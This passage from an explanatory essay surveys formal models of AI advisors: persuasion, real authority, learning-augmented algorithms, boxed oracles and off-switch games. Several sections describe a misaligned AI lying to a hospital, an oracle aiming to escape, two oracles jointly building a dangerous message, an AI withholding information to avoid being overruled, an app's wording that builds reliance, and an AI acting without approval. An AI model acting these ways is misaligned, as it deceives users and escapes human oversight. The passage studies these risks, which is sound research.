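This holds at every ε, so the steady decline that Oberman proved for a person whose fallback ignores the message also applies to one who reads it. The decline also follows directly from the recursion. Under the echo condition, some message is no better for the person than their own best action, so the worst message is no better either. Raising ε therefore moves weight from the best-action term to the worst-message term, which is no larger.

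The argument would still hold if the person knew the advisor's whole strategy in advance, which is more than they could learn from reading its messages. Tessler and colleagues proved the equivalent result for their robots, showing that the agent gets the same value whether it commits to a policy before or after the adversary does.

It is essential that each round goes entirely one way or the other. In another model that Tessler and colleagues studied, the two actions blend, as if two people were holding the same steering wheel. Suppose the agent has 70% of the grip and the adversary 30%, each can push anywhere from −1 to 1, and the reward is the square of the combined push. An agent that commits to one direction secures only 0.16, because the adversary pushes the other way. An agent that sees the adversary's push first secures 0.49. (So does one that tosses a coin between hard left and hard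 right.)

*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) gives an example in which randomizing does not make up for missing information. The result of each action depends on which of two sets of transition probabilities an adversary has picked. A controller that has to use one fixed rule can do no better than toss a coin, which averages 0 a round, while one that learns which set the adversary picked can choose the matching action and average 0.5.

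In Oberman's model, reading the advisor's messages can still help when the advisor isn't the worst possible one. In the choice between the pass and the valley, someone who could tell from an app's early messages that it would never misdirect them could safely take the job across the pass and get 10, while a cautious person who ignored the messages would take the valley job and get 8. The guarantee doesn't include this gain, because it has to hold even against an app that will send the car over the edge.

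Reading the messages might also raise the guarantee if messages could change ε. For example, a driver who noticed that today's message would make them more obedient tomorrow might want to leave the pass today. The value of their own action would then depend on the message, and the two parts of the recursion would no longer separate.

### Nothing to learn, and nothing to forget

In the worst case, a person gains nothing by reading the advice, because the model assumes they already see the whole state and know what each of their actions is likely to bring about. A navigation app could direct them to the right, but if a lorry had overturned on the left, they would already know. Most people use a navigation app because they don't know such things, so we can learn little from the result about advice that informs as well as directs.

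Oberman's model also holds the person's unaided competence fixed, so it always compares them with what they could do when the advisor arrived. He acknowledges that skill fades with disuse. This would lower what the person can attain even if ε and their goals stayed the same and the advisor had no incentive to cause it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models reliance and skill as changing together, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports evidence that unaided performance does suffer.

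Suppose the skilled driver who follows the app two days in three loses skill in this way, and their own chance of finding the station falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If they then stopped using the app, the model would put their guarantee back at 0.9, but their actual guarantee would be only 0.3.

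## When the person draws their own conclusions from advice

A driver who opens a navigation app to check the traffic treats its message as evidence, compares the roads again, and takes the usual one if it still looks best. Oberman's theorem requires a fallback that doesn't depend on the message, but here the fallback is the usual road, which the driver weighs against the others after reading the message.

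### The value of information

Suppose the river road is worth 1 when it is clear and 0 when it is blocked, which happens on 30% of days, and the ring road is always worth 0.6. Without an app, the driver takes the river road and averages 0.7. An app then reports each morning whether the river road is clear, and it is right 90% of the time on both clear and blocked days. It reports a blockage on 34% of days. On those days the river road is blocked with probability 0.79, so the driver takes the ring road. On the other days the river road is clear with probability 0.95, so the driver takes it. The driver's average rises to 0.83.

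David Blackwell, and later I. J. Good, proved general results of this kind. Someone who knows how an advisor's messages depend on the facts, and who updates correctly, can't expect to do worse by listening to the advisor than by ignoring them. After any message, the person picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The option they would have chosen without advice is still available, so their choice has at least as high an expected payoff as that option. Averaged over all the messages the advisor might send, that option's expected payoff is the same as it was before the advice, so on average the person expects to do at least as well with advice as without it.

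The advisor's motives don't matter to this argument. An app that reports the opposite of the truth every day is as useful as one that is always right, if the driver knows the reports are reversed. Either app raises the average to 0.88, while one that reports at random leaves it at 0.7.

The argument assumes that reading the message takes no time or effort and that the message doesn't change the payoffs. If the app sends thousands of drivers to the ring road at once, the ring road is no longer worth 0.6. Most importantly, the driver must be right about the advisor, because misplaced trust can push people below their fallback. A driver who fully trusts the app that always lies takes the river road only on days when it is blocked, and averages 0.42. Ignoring good advice can't push people below their fallback, so a driver who wrongly dismisses a perfect app as random still gets 0.7.

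*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites a survey that found 56 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reporting that people did worse with AI assistance than they could have done alone.

Drawing one's own conclusions can also be worth more than handing over the decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and an AI with the same aims puts it at either 60% or 40%. The person believes the AI is badly underconfident, and that it always rains when the AI says 60% and never when it says 40%. Somebody then offers a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows in advance. At every price, letting the AI decide is at least as good as deciding without it. But if the price is 0.9, the AI always declines, while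 a person who treats 60% as certain rain accepts whenever the AI gives that figure and makes 0.05 on average. If the price is 0.3, the AI always accepts and makes 0.2 on average, the same as the person would make without it, while a person who interprets its figures makes 0.35.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The value-of-information argument concerns only the reader's payoff and doesn't show how much the advisor can change what the reader does. Kamenica (2019) describes persuasion as a third way to influence people, besides changing their incentives and making actions easier for them. In his field, the persuader gives information to someone who understands where it comes from and responds rationally.

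*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A judge must convict or acquit each defendant, and her payoff is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the result honestly.

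With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor could order a test that reveals the truth, and she would convict 30%. He does better with a cruder test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, this test incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt. Convicting and acquitting are then equally good for the judge, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. (If the test incriminated slightly fewer innocent people, she would strictly prefer to.)

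| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. Bayes's rule requires only that her estimates of the probability of guilt average 30%, which is where she started, and they do, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because her decision is all or nothing. She convicts whether the probability of guilt is 50% or 100%, so for every 100 defendants he has the test group the 30 who are guilty with 30 who are innocent. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever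 test he ordered.

The measures of control give very different results for this courtroom, because a person can keep the whole value of their fallback while somebody else determines most of what they do. The judge can secure 0.7 per case by acquitting everyone, with or without the prosecutor, so she has lost none of that value. But his reports change 60% of verdicts from what she would have decided without them, so the advisor's deviation is 0.6.

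The influence coefficient does no better, because a fixed ε can't represent how the judge's compliance depends on the advisor's behavior. An observer who saw her do what every report suggests would set ε to 1. Oberman's formula would then give her a guarantee of 0, because an advisor she always followed could have every innocent person convicted and every guilty one acquitted. But she follows the reports only because they are informative enough. If the test incriminated more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, she would think innocence more likely even after an incriminating result, and she would go back to acquitting everyone.

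Her values matter too. Suppose she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only if the chance of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor's best test then produces 33 convictions per 100 cases, about 3 of them wrongful. Her stricter standard forces him to provide much better evidence, though by that standard she still gains nothing from it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's strongest assumption is that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result. If he could report whatever he liked, he would report guilt every time, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. They argue that the assumption is reasonable where the rules for gathering or releasing information are fixed in advance, as when an agency chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. They also prove that no other form of communication would do better for the prosecutor, so he can get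 at most 60% of defendants convicted. That limit depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor works. If the prosecutor reported guilt for every defendant and the judge believed the reports came from a perfect test, the judge would convict everyone and be right only 30% of the time.

The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes. If she thought that 28% of defendants were guilty instead of 30%, the same incriminating result would raise her belief only to about 48%, and he would get no convictions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. That could happen if anywhere from 20% to 70% of them are guilty. The figure is 20% if half of those convicted are guilty and everyone acquitted is innocent, and 70% if everyone convicted is guilty and so are half of those acquitted. An advisor that has learned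 a great deal about its user is in a much stronger position than this prosecutor.

### Formal and real authority

The judge always receives some evidence, but in many decisions the person with the right to decide has no information of their own and sees only a proposal from someone who does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. They wrote about shareholders, directors and managers, but their model also fits anyone who approves an advisor's suggestions.

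Suppose a shop owner's assistant is looking for a new supplier. The candidates all look alike at first, and some would be ruinous, so neither the owner nor the assistant would pick one without knowing more. The owner has probability E of finding out what each supplier offers, and the assistant has probability e. The best supplier for the owner is worth B to her. The assistant's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. Staying with the present supplier is worth 0.

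If the owner is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the assistant is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is more than 0. If neither is informed, nothing changes. She therefore approves his proposal without knowing better with probability

(1 − E) × e,

and her expected payoff, before the cost of finding things out, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose E = 0.2, e = 0.9, α = 0.7 and B = 1. The owner makes the choice herself 20% of the time, approves the assistant's proposal 72% of the time and keeps the old supplier 8% of the time. She earns 0.70, compared with 0.20 without an assistant. She could veto every proposal and is much better off not doing so, but the assistant has real authority over 72% of the decisions. As in the courtroom, the advisor's deviation is large (0.72) and the person's loss is zero.

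The assistant's authority depends on how bad the status quo is. If the present supplier were worth 0.75 to the owner, she would turn down proposals worth 0.7 on average, and the assistant would have no real authority. She would accept the same proposals if the present supplier's value to her fell below 0.7. Similarly, a driver who has forgotten the way would accept any plausible route, because it is better than staying put.

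A veto can still be useful to someone who knows nothing. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of three plausible projects would harm the principal. If the agent can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out, though she still won't know which of the other two is better for her. This works only with evidence she can verify, so it would do little against an advisor that gives recommendations without evidence.

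The owner can be worse off for knowing more. The assistant gains less from research if she is likely to overrule him, so his effort, e, falls as her chance of being informed, E, rises. If e = 1 − E, the owner earns 0.70 when she is never informed, but only 0.65 when she is informed 20% of the time. She has to be informed more than 57% of the time to earn more than 0.70. This doesn't contradict the value-of-information argument, which assumes that the advisor behaves the same way whatever the reader knows.

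An AI system won't lose motivation in quite this way, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a related problem in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They suggest, in what they call a speculative argument, that a strategic AI would consider what people know as well as how often they intervene, and so might have reasons to withhold the information people need to overrule it. Overload is a more ordinary danger. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal with too many matters to investigate endorses many poor proposals. Similarly, someone who consults an assistant about everything has less time to check each answer.

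### Using advice from a source nobody vouches for

The judge and the owner both know roughly how their advisor behaves. Computer scientists have asked what someone can do without that knowledge. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024, first presented in 2018), Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina study a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100. With hindsight, the skier would buy on the first day of a long season and rent throughout a short one.

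A skier with no advice can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. In the worst case this costs 199 when 100 would have been enough, so the skier never pays more than twice the ideal cost. Without randomness, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 for skis of every price.

Now suppose an app predicts the length of the season. A skier who follows the prediction either buys at once or never buys, and pays the ideal cost if the prediction is right. But if the app predicts a short season and the skier is still renting on day 1,000, they have paid ten times the ideal cost, and that multiple grows with each further day of renting. Kumar and colleagues' rule uses a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the app predicts at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. Otherwise, the skier waits until day 100/λ to buy. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the ideal if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times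 the ideal however wrong it is.

| λ | Day of purchase if the app predicts a long season | Highest cost ratio if the prediction is right | Highest cost ratio if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the no-advice rule) | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

For example, at λ = 0.5 a skier who expects a long season rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 in total. If the season is long, the ideal cost is 100, so the ratio is 1.49. If the season ends on day 50, the ideal cost is 50 and the ratio is 2.98.

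A low λ means a lot of trust, so λ runs in the opposite direction to the influence coefficient. The skier also lets the prediction shift the day of purchase, within a limit set beforehand, instead of choosing at random whether to obey or ignore the app. This limit protects them against any error, including a deliberate lie, and they don't need any beliefs about where the prediction came from. But it has a drawback that the driver with correct beliefs didn't face, because every λ below 1 makes the worst case worse than the ratio of 2 that the skier could guarantee by ignoring the app.

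Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that no rule without randomness can improve one of these limits without worsening the other. Choosing the purchase day at random does better on average cost. At λ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' random version guarantees about 1.27 if the prediction is right and 2.6 if it is wrong.

Li, Christianson and Li (2025) point out in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that the trade-off is also less harsh for some predictions than for others. If the app predicts a short season, the skier can still plan to buy on day 100. They pay the ideal cost if the prediction is right, because the season ends before then, and at most twice the ideal if it is wrong. Waiting until day 200, as the original rule requires at λ = 0.5, gains nothing if the prediction is exactly right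 and risks costing three times the ideal. Waiting does help if the prediction is slightly off. A skier who expected 99 days and gets 101 pays 101 by waiting and 199 by buying on day 100.

### An AI of unknown alignment

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) apply similar worst-case reasoning to an AI whose aims may be the same as its user's or exactly opposite. A hospital knows that 40% of its patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without advice, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0, since treating everybody would give −0.2.

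The hospital then gives the AI another attribute, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the patients in the smaller group are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital gets 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the smaller group is again exactly those who need treatment, but the AI falsely reports that nobody in it does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with the hospital's records. The hospital therefore treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6 per patient.

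The hospital ends up below 0 in expectation here because it takes any report that fits its records at face value. This could never happen if it knew how each kind of AI behaves and updated accordingly.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit what the AI sees. If the attribute singles out slightly less than 20% of patients, a lying AI can no longer get the larger group treated. The hospital would treat that group only if at least half of it needed treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients, and the records rule that out. The AI can at most get the smaller group treated, rightly or wrongly.

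| What the AI sees | Payoff if it helps | Payoff if it harms | Best if the chance of misalignment is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An attribute that singles out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that singles out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The last column weights the best and worst cases by the probability that the AI is misaligned. This is somewhat cautious, because a misaligned AI might not know enough to do the most harm, but it also assumes that the attribute is perfectly informative to an aligned AI.

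How far the AI can lie depends on how much the hospital already knows. If only 25% of patients needed treatment, no lie could get a majority of them treated. The AI can lie most where the records are least informative. In a group where 52% need treatment, the cautious middle option would let the AI influence the treatment of only 4% of patients. People who ask for advice when they have little idea of the answer are in the same position as this group.

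The three options in the table concern one kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues ask when a person should be willing to let an AI make every decision. They restate an earlier result that if the AI shares the person's values, the person should be willing to do this only if they *totally trust* the AI. Total trust means that, for any quantity, if the person learns that the AI expects it to be at least some amount, the person must expect at least that amount too. The condition is much stricter when the AI's values may differ from the person's. If the person would still prefer one act to another after learning what the AI believes and wants, and the AI doesn't share that preference, then a wide enough range of possible decisions includes at least one that the person would rather make alone.

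Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is too high for most purposes. People sensibly let advisors manage their investments, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisors know more. Delegating a particular kind of decision to an AI can be worthwhile even if its values differ noticeably from the person's, provided its knowledge makes up for the difference. Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable AI may face different decisions than the person would have, some with better options and some with higher stakes, so its record on the person's usual problems could be misleading.

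### Withholding advice

Wolczynski and colleagues set out to build advisors that help experts where they can and otherwise leave them no worse off than working alone. In their setting, an expert such as a radiologist first makes a diagnosis, and the AI may then offer its own. Advice can improve the decision only if it contradicts the expert, but contradictory advice takes up the expert's time. The AI therefore offers advice only when the expected benefit outweighs the time it would take.

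A simplified calculation shows why the same system should advise some experts and not others. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the diagnosis is yes or no, and the expert's errors are independent of the AI's. When the AI disagrees with an expert who is right 80% of the time, the AI is right in 69% of cases. If the expert accepts half of such advice, each disagreement adds about 0.19 correct diagnoses on average, so the advice is worthwhile if that gain outweighs the burden of the interruption. When the AI disagrees with an expert who is right 95% of the time, the AI is right in only 32% of cases, so its advice would do harm even if the interruption were no burden.

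Wolczynski and colleagues estimate these quantities for each expert from data on past decisions, confidence and responses to advice. In tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour, their advisors added more value than the alternatives and otherwise avoided making the experts worse. The experiments support this design aim, but they don't guarantee protection against an advisor with other goals, since the AI decides when to give advice. The method also depends on accurate estimates, which go out of date if the expert's skill or trust changes.

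Experts can also draw conclusions from an AI's silence. If a radiologist takes the silence as agreement, she may stop double-checking her first diagnosis. But the AI may have stayed silent because it judged her more likely to be right than itself, based on her accuracy when she was still double-checking.

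## What changes when the advisor can say more

The influence coefficient ε measures how often a person follows advice. The channel is the set of messages the advisor can send and the result of following each one. Two drivers who each follow a navigation app half of the time have the same ε, but the channels differ if one app offers a few checked routes and the other can suggest anything.

### A longer menu at the same ε

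Suppose a driver reaches the station with probability 0.6 without an app and follows an app with ε = 0.5. The app has only one message, a vetted route that leads to the station with probability 0.9. The driver's guarantee is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, which is better than driving without the app. The developer then adds a second route that leads there with probability 0.1. The driver relies on the app as much as before, but the guarantee falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The most the app can change the driver's chance of arriving rises from 0.15 to 0.25.

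At a fixed ε, adding messages can never raise the guarantee or reduce the advisor's deviation, because the advisor can still send all the old ones. The guarantee is calculated from the messages that are worst for the person, and the deviation from those that move events furthest.

Even a harmless addition can lower the guarantee, as the middle row of this table shows.

| Messages the app can send | Guarantee at ε = 0.25 | At ε = 0.5 | At ε = 1 |
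| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 0.9 route | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| The 0.9 route and "go the way you know" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The 0.9 route and the 0.1 route | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

If the app tells a driver to take the route they already know, they do no worse than they would without the app. But they can no longer count on doing better, because the app might never give any other advice.

The table also shows that greater reliance doesn't always weaken the guarantee. With the vetted route alone, the driver can secure more by following the app more often.

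### The echo condition

Oberman rules out menus like the one in the top row by assuming the echo condition. This condition requires that, for every action the person could take in each state, some message or random mix of messages directs exactly that action and leads to the same next states with the same probabilities.

The message "Go the way you know" meets the condition by itself. The menu with the 0.9 and 0.1 routes meets it through a mix. If the app sends the good route five times in eight and the bad one three times in eight, the driver reaches the station with probability 0.6, the same as when driving alone. (All the routes count as the same action, "drive".) The vetted route alone fails the condition because the app then has no message or mix of messages that reproduces the driver's own chances. The condition requires only that the channel can reproduce what the person could do alone,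 so it may also contain messages that lead to places the person could never reach unaided.

Oberman's result that a higher ε never raises the guaranteed value for any utility depends on this condition. So does the corresponding result that a higher ε never shrinks the set of futures the advisor can bring about. In the proof, a more influential advisor imitates a less influential one. For example, an advisor with ε = 0.3 imitates one with ε = 0.1.

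1. Fix the person's plan, which doesn't depend on the messages, and fix what the advisor with ε = 0.1 would send in every situation.
2. In each round, the advisor with ε = 0.3 sends that same message with probability 0.1/0.3, or one third. Otherwise it draws an action from the person's plan and sends an echo of it.
3. The person therefore follows the weaker advisor's message with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 and follows an echo with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. With probability 0.7 they act on their own.
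4. Following an echo has the same results, with the same probabilities, as acting on the plan. Together these cases have probability 0.9, so the round is statistically identical to one with the weaker advisor.
5. This is true after every possible history, so whole futures also have the same probabilities. The person's plan depends only on past states and actions, so it responds in the same way too.
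6. Whatever the weaker advisor could do to this plan, the stronger one can do as well. The worst case for each plan is therefore at least as bad at 0.3 as at 0.1, and so is the worst case for the best plan.

Steps 1 to 5 also prove the result for the advisor, because they show that it can still produce every future it could at the lower ε.

The imitator has to know the person's plan, but not which action the plan happens to produce in a given round. The definition of the guarantee allows this because the advisor chooses its messages after the person has chosen a plan. A real advisor would often have to guess its user's plan.

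Under the theorem, the guarantee can stay the same or fall. It falls only if some message is harmful. Oberman shows that if in every state some message leaves the person at least g worse off than any action of their own would, counting its effect on later rounds, then raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the guarantee by at least 0.2g. In the A/B example, where A has value to the person and B has none, g is 1. At γ = 0.9, the guarantee falls by 2, from 9 to 7, which is ten times this minimum because the harm recurs in every round.

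### An advisor that cannot say "do A"

Oberman's counterexample shows why the advisor's side needs the condition. Suppose the person does A when left alone, the advisor's goal is for them to do A, and its only message is "do B". At ε = 0.1, the person still does A 90% of the time. At ε = 0.9, they do A only 10% of the time, so the advisor achieves its goal less often as the person becomes more compliant. If the advisor could also say "do A", it could achieve its goal every time at any ε.

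The advisor's deviation nevertheless rises with ε, from 0.1 to 0.9, because the messages move the person further from what they would have done. The advisor can no longer leave things as they are. A measure of how much an advisor can change what happens will miss this loss, because it does not count the ability to choose to change nothing.

The person's side is different, because someone who values A can still guarantee only 1 − ε a round when "do A" is missing. This suggests that the person's side of the result holds under a weaker condition than the full echo condition. The one-round recursion confirms this, though the check is not in Oberman's paper. Raising ε moves weight from the person's best action to the worst message. If each state has at least one message that is no better for the person than their own best action, counting both the immediate payoff and the guaranteed value of what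 follows, then each state's value falls or stays the same as ε rises. Using the new values for later rounds can't bring it back up.

The result holds for every utility at once if, in each state, the channel contains a message that repeats one of the actions open to the person. Any of these actions will do, because none can be better than the best one, whatever the person wants. In the example, "Do B" meets this requirement, even though the channel can't repeat A. Unlike the imitation proof, this argument doesn't require the advisor to know the person's plan.

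Conversely, if every available message is at least as good as the person's own best action in every state, relying more on the advisor can only raise the guarantee. This is a demanding standard for vetting a menu, because it compares each message with what that particular person could do alone. The 0.9 route helps a driver who reaches the station 60% of the time alone, but it would lower the guarantee of one who gets there 95% of the time.

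Vetting must also account for later rounds. Suppose a shortcut gets the driver to the station with probability 0.9 today but ruins the car, so every later day is worth 0. The shortcut beats the driver's own 0.6 if only today counts. But at ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an app that always recommends the shortcut reduces the driver's total from 6 to about 1.4.

### Free text

Oberman regards the echo condition as realistic for language models because they can write any text up to some length, so they can tell the person to do whatever they were going to do, or to "carry on as you were". This seems right for most actions that people can describe. It is less obvious for skills that suffer when people think about them, since a pianist told which finger to use next may play worse than one left alone. The weaker condition above doesn't require perfect imitation, so the guarantee still couldn't rise with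 ε as long as the model could recommend something no better than the person's own best action.

Free text can also contain the 0.1 route, or something worse, so a person with an advisor that can write anything isn't guaranteed to do better than they would alone, however good its usual advice is. Showing that the advisor helps requires evidence about which messages it actually sends.

An advisor can also use free text to increase a person's later reliance on it, which a check on each message's recommendation would miss. Suppose a driver always takes the river road, and every morning the app writes, "The river road is clear, as I predicted. You can leave the traffic to me." The recommendation doesn't change today's journey, but the rest of the message may make the driver more likely to follow the app tomorrow. In Oberman's model, a message's effect on later reliance is separate from the action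 it directs, so a message can increase ε while moving the person by exactly zero. No limit on how far a single message may move the person would block such a message.

The wording of a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may choose a phrasing that makes it self-fulfilling, if it can phrase the answer in many ways. But people who ask about future risks usually want a warning they can act on to prevent what it predicts.

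### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper proposing the counterfactual oracle also describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a list of permitted answers. A choice among k answers carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice among 32 answers at most 5. A hundred words chosen freely from a vocabulary of a thousand could carry almost 1,000 bits.

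Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and could persuade or trick people into releasing it with some message. The designers must keep every such message off the list of permitted messages. One way is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably, but it is hard to imagine a single "yes" persuading anyone to release the oracle.

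A short answer can still be useful. The oracle might name one company from a list of k and receive a reward based on how that company's shares perform over the following week. If the company ranks r-th, the reward is (k − r)/(k − 1). With eleven companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the sixth earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0. For questions with no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out.

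The oracle must optimize only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. Using several oracles doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when people read the whole. The two lists of 32 safe answers combine into 1,024 messages that nobody has vetted. If the designers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, the oracles can't do this.

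People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so its answers can also change the events they predict. Suppose the oracle is asked whether company X's or Y's shares will rise more. If it said nothing, X's would rise by 5% and Y's by 4%, but being named adds 3 percentage points. Whichever company it names will then rise more, so the oracle is scored as correct either way and effectively picks the winner. If being named added only half a point, X's shares would rise more whichever company it named. Armstrong and O'Rourke call questions where this holds *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same as it would have been if the oracle had said nothing. They recommend asking only these questions or ones whose answers don't depend on what the oracle says.

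The number of bits an advisor can send is a poor guide to how much the person can guarantee. A menu of 1,024 routes that each lead to the station with probability 0.9 or more carries 10 bits and leaves the half-reliant driver with a guarantee of at least 0.75. The menu with the 0.9 and 0.1 routes carries 1 bit and leaves the driver with a guarantee of 0.35. In the A/B example, one bit is enough for the advisor to say "do A" or "do B", and a longer message couldn't lower the guarantee further. A narrow channel does prevent elaborate persuasion. It also lets people inspect every permitted answer before the oracle can use it, though this protects the person only if the inspectors can tell which answers are bad.

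### An AI that can ask or act

So far, the advisor could send the worst available message. If the advisor shares the person's goals and each understands how the other will behave, adding messages has the opposite effect. An app designed to get the driver to the station ignores the 0.1 route, so the driver still arrives with probability 0.75.

Researchers have studied this cooperative case with AI systems that can act as well as talk. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the robot off. The human knows whether the action is good, so a robot that is unsure benefits from waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that each side may know something the other doesn't, but keeps the assumption that both want the same outcome.

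In one example, an AI writes code to delete some files for a person. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits for approval only with modern code. The person then knows that a request for approval means modern code, and still approves only on version 2.0. The AI avoids oversight half of the time even though it wants exactly what the person wants.

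If the AI could say which code it had written, it could always wait for the person's decision. The person would approve every good combination and reject every bad one, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an AI that can communicate everything it has observed never needs to bypass the person. They also prove that adding messages never lowers the best average payoff the pair can achieve, because the pair can ignore the new ones.

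Garber and colleagues show that an additional message can make the AI defer less. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which the AI sees A1, A2 or A3, and the person sees B1, B2, B3 or B4. The person's four observations are equally likely. A1 and A2 each have a small probability p, and A3 has probability 1 − 2p.

With the published payoffs, the AI can do equally well by always waiting, so the example doesn't quite work. Changing three numbers in the A3 column, from −1, −1 and 1 to −2, −2 and 3, fixes this. In the corrected table, each figure is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of what the AI sees. A plan's average payoff is the sum of the figures where the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

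| What the person sees | AI sees A1 | AI sees A2 | AI sees A3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The next table compares the plan of always waiting with the plan of acting at once on A3 and waiting otherwise. In each row, no other plan does better than the higher of the two figures.

| Messages the AI can choose from | Average if it always waits | Average if it acts at once on A3 |
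| --- | --- | --- |
| One (so it can tell the person nothing) | 7.5 | 7.25 |
| Two | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| Three | 10.75 | 9.75 |

With one message, the AI does best by always waiting, and the person approves only on B4. With two messages, it can tell the person whether it has seen A1 or A2, but it has no third message for A3. If A3 shared a message with A2, the person couldn't tell which one the AI had seen. The AI therefore acts at once on A3, which keeps both messages clear but does some harm when the person sees B1 or B2, which is half the time. It waits only when it sees A1 or A2, which has probability 2p. If p is 0.05, it goes from always waiting to waiting 10% of the time. A third message brings it back to always waiting.

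If the AI could only talk, it would not have this option and would have to wait every time. The middle column shows that in that case the pair would do better with each additional message. The person loses oversight when the AI can also act and its channel is too narrow to convey everything it knows.

An AI may also wait more often when the person can tell it more. In another of the paper's examples, the AI waits 20% of the time when the person can tell it nothing and 40% when they can send it one bit before it decides. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.3. Restricting what people can tell an AI, in the hope that it will ask them more often, could therefore have the opposite effect.

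Garber and colleagues list whether such games are common as an open question. They also assume a single round, a rational person, and requests for approval that have no downside. They point out that a shared payoff may leave out part of what the person cares about, such as being asked, in which case the person may not prefer the plan with the highest payoff.

### A person who doesn't interpret the request

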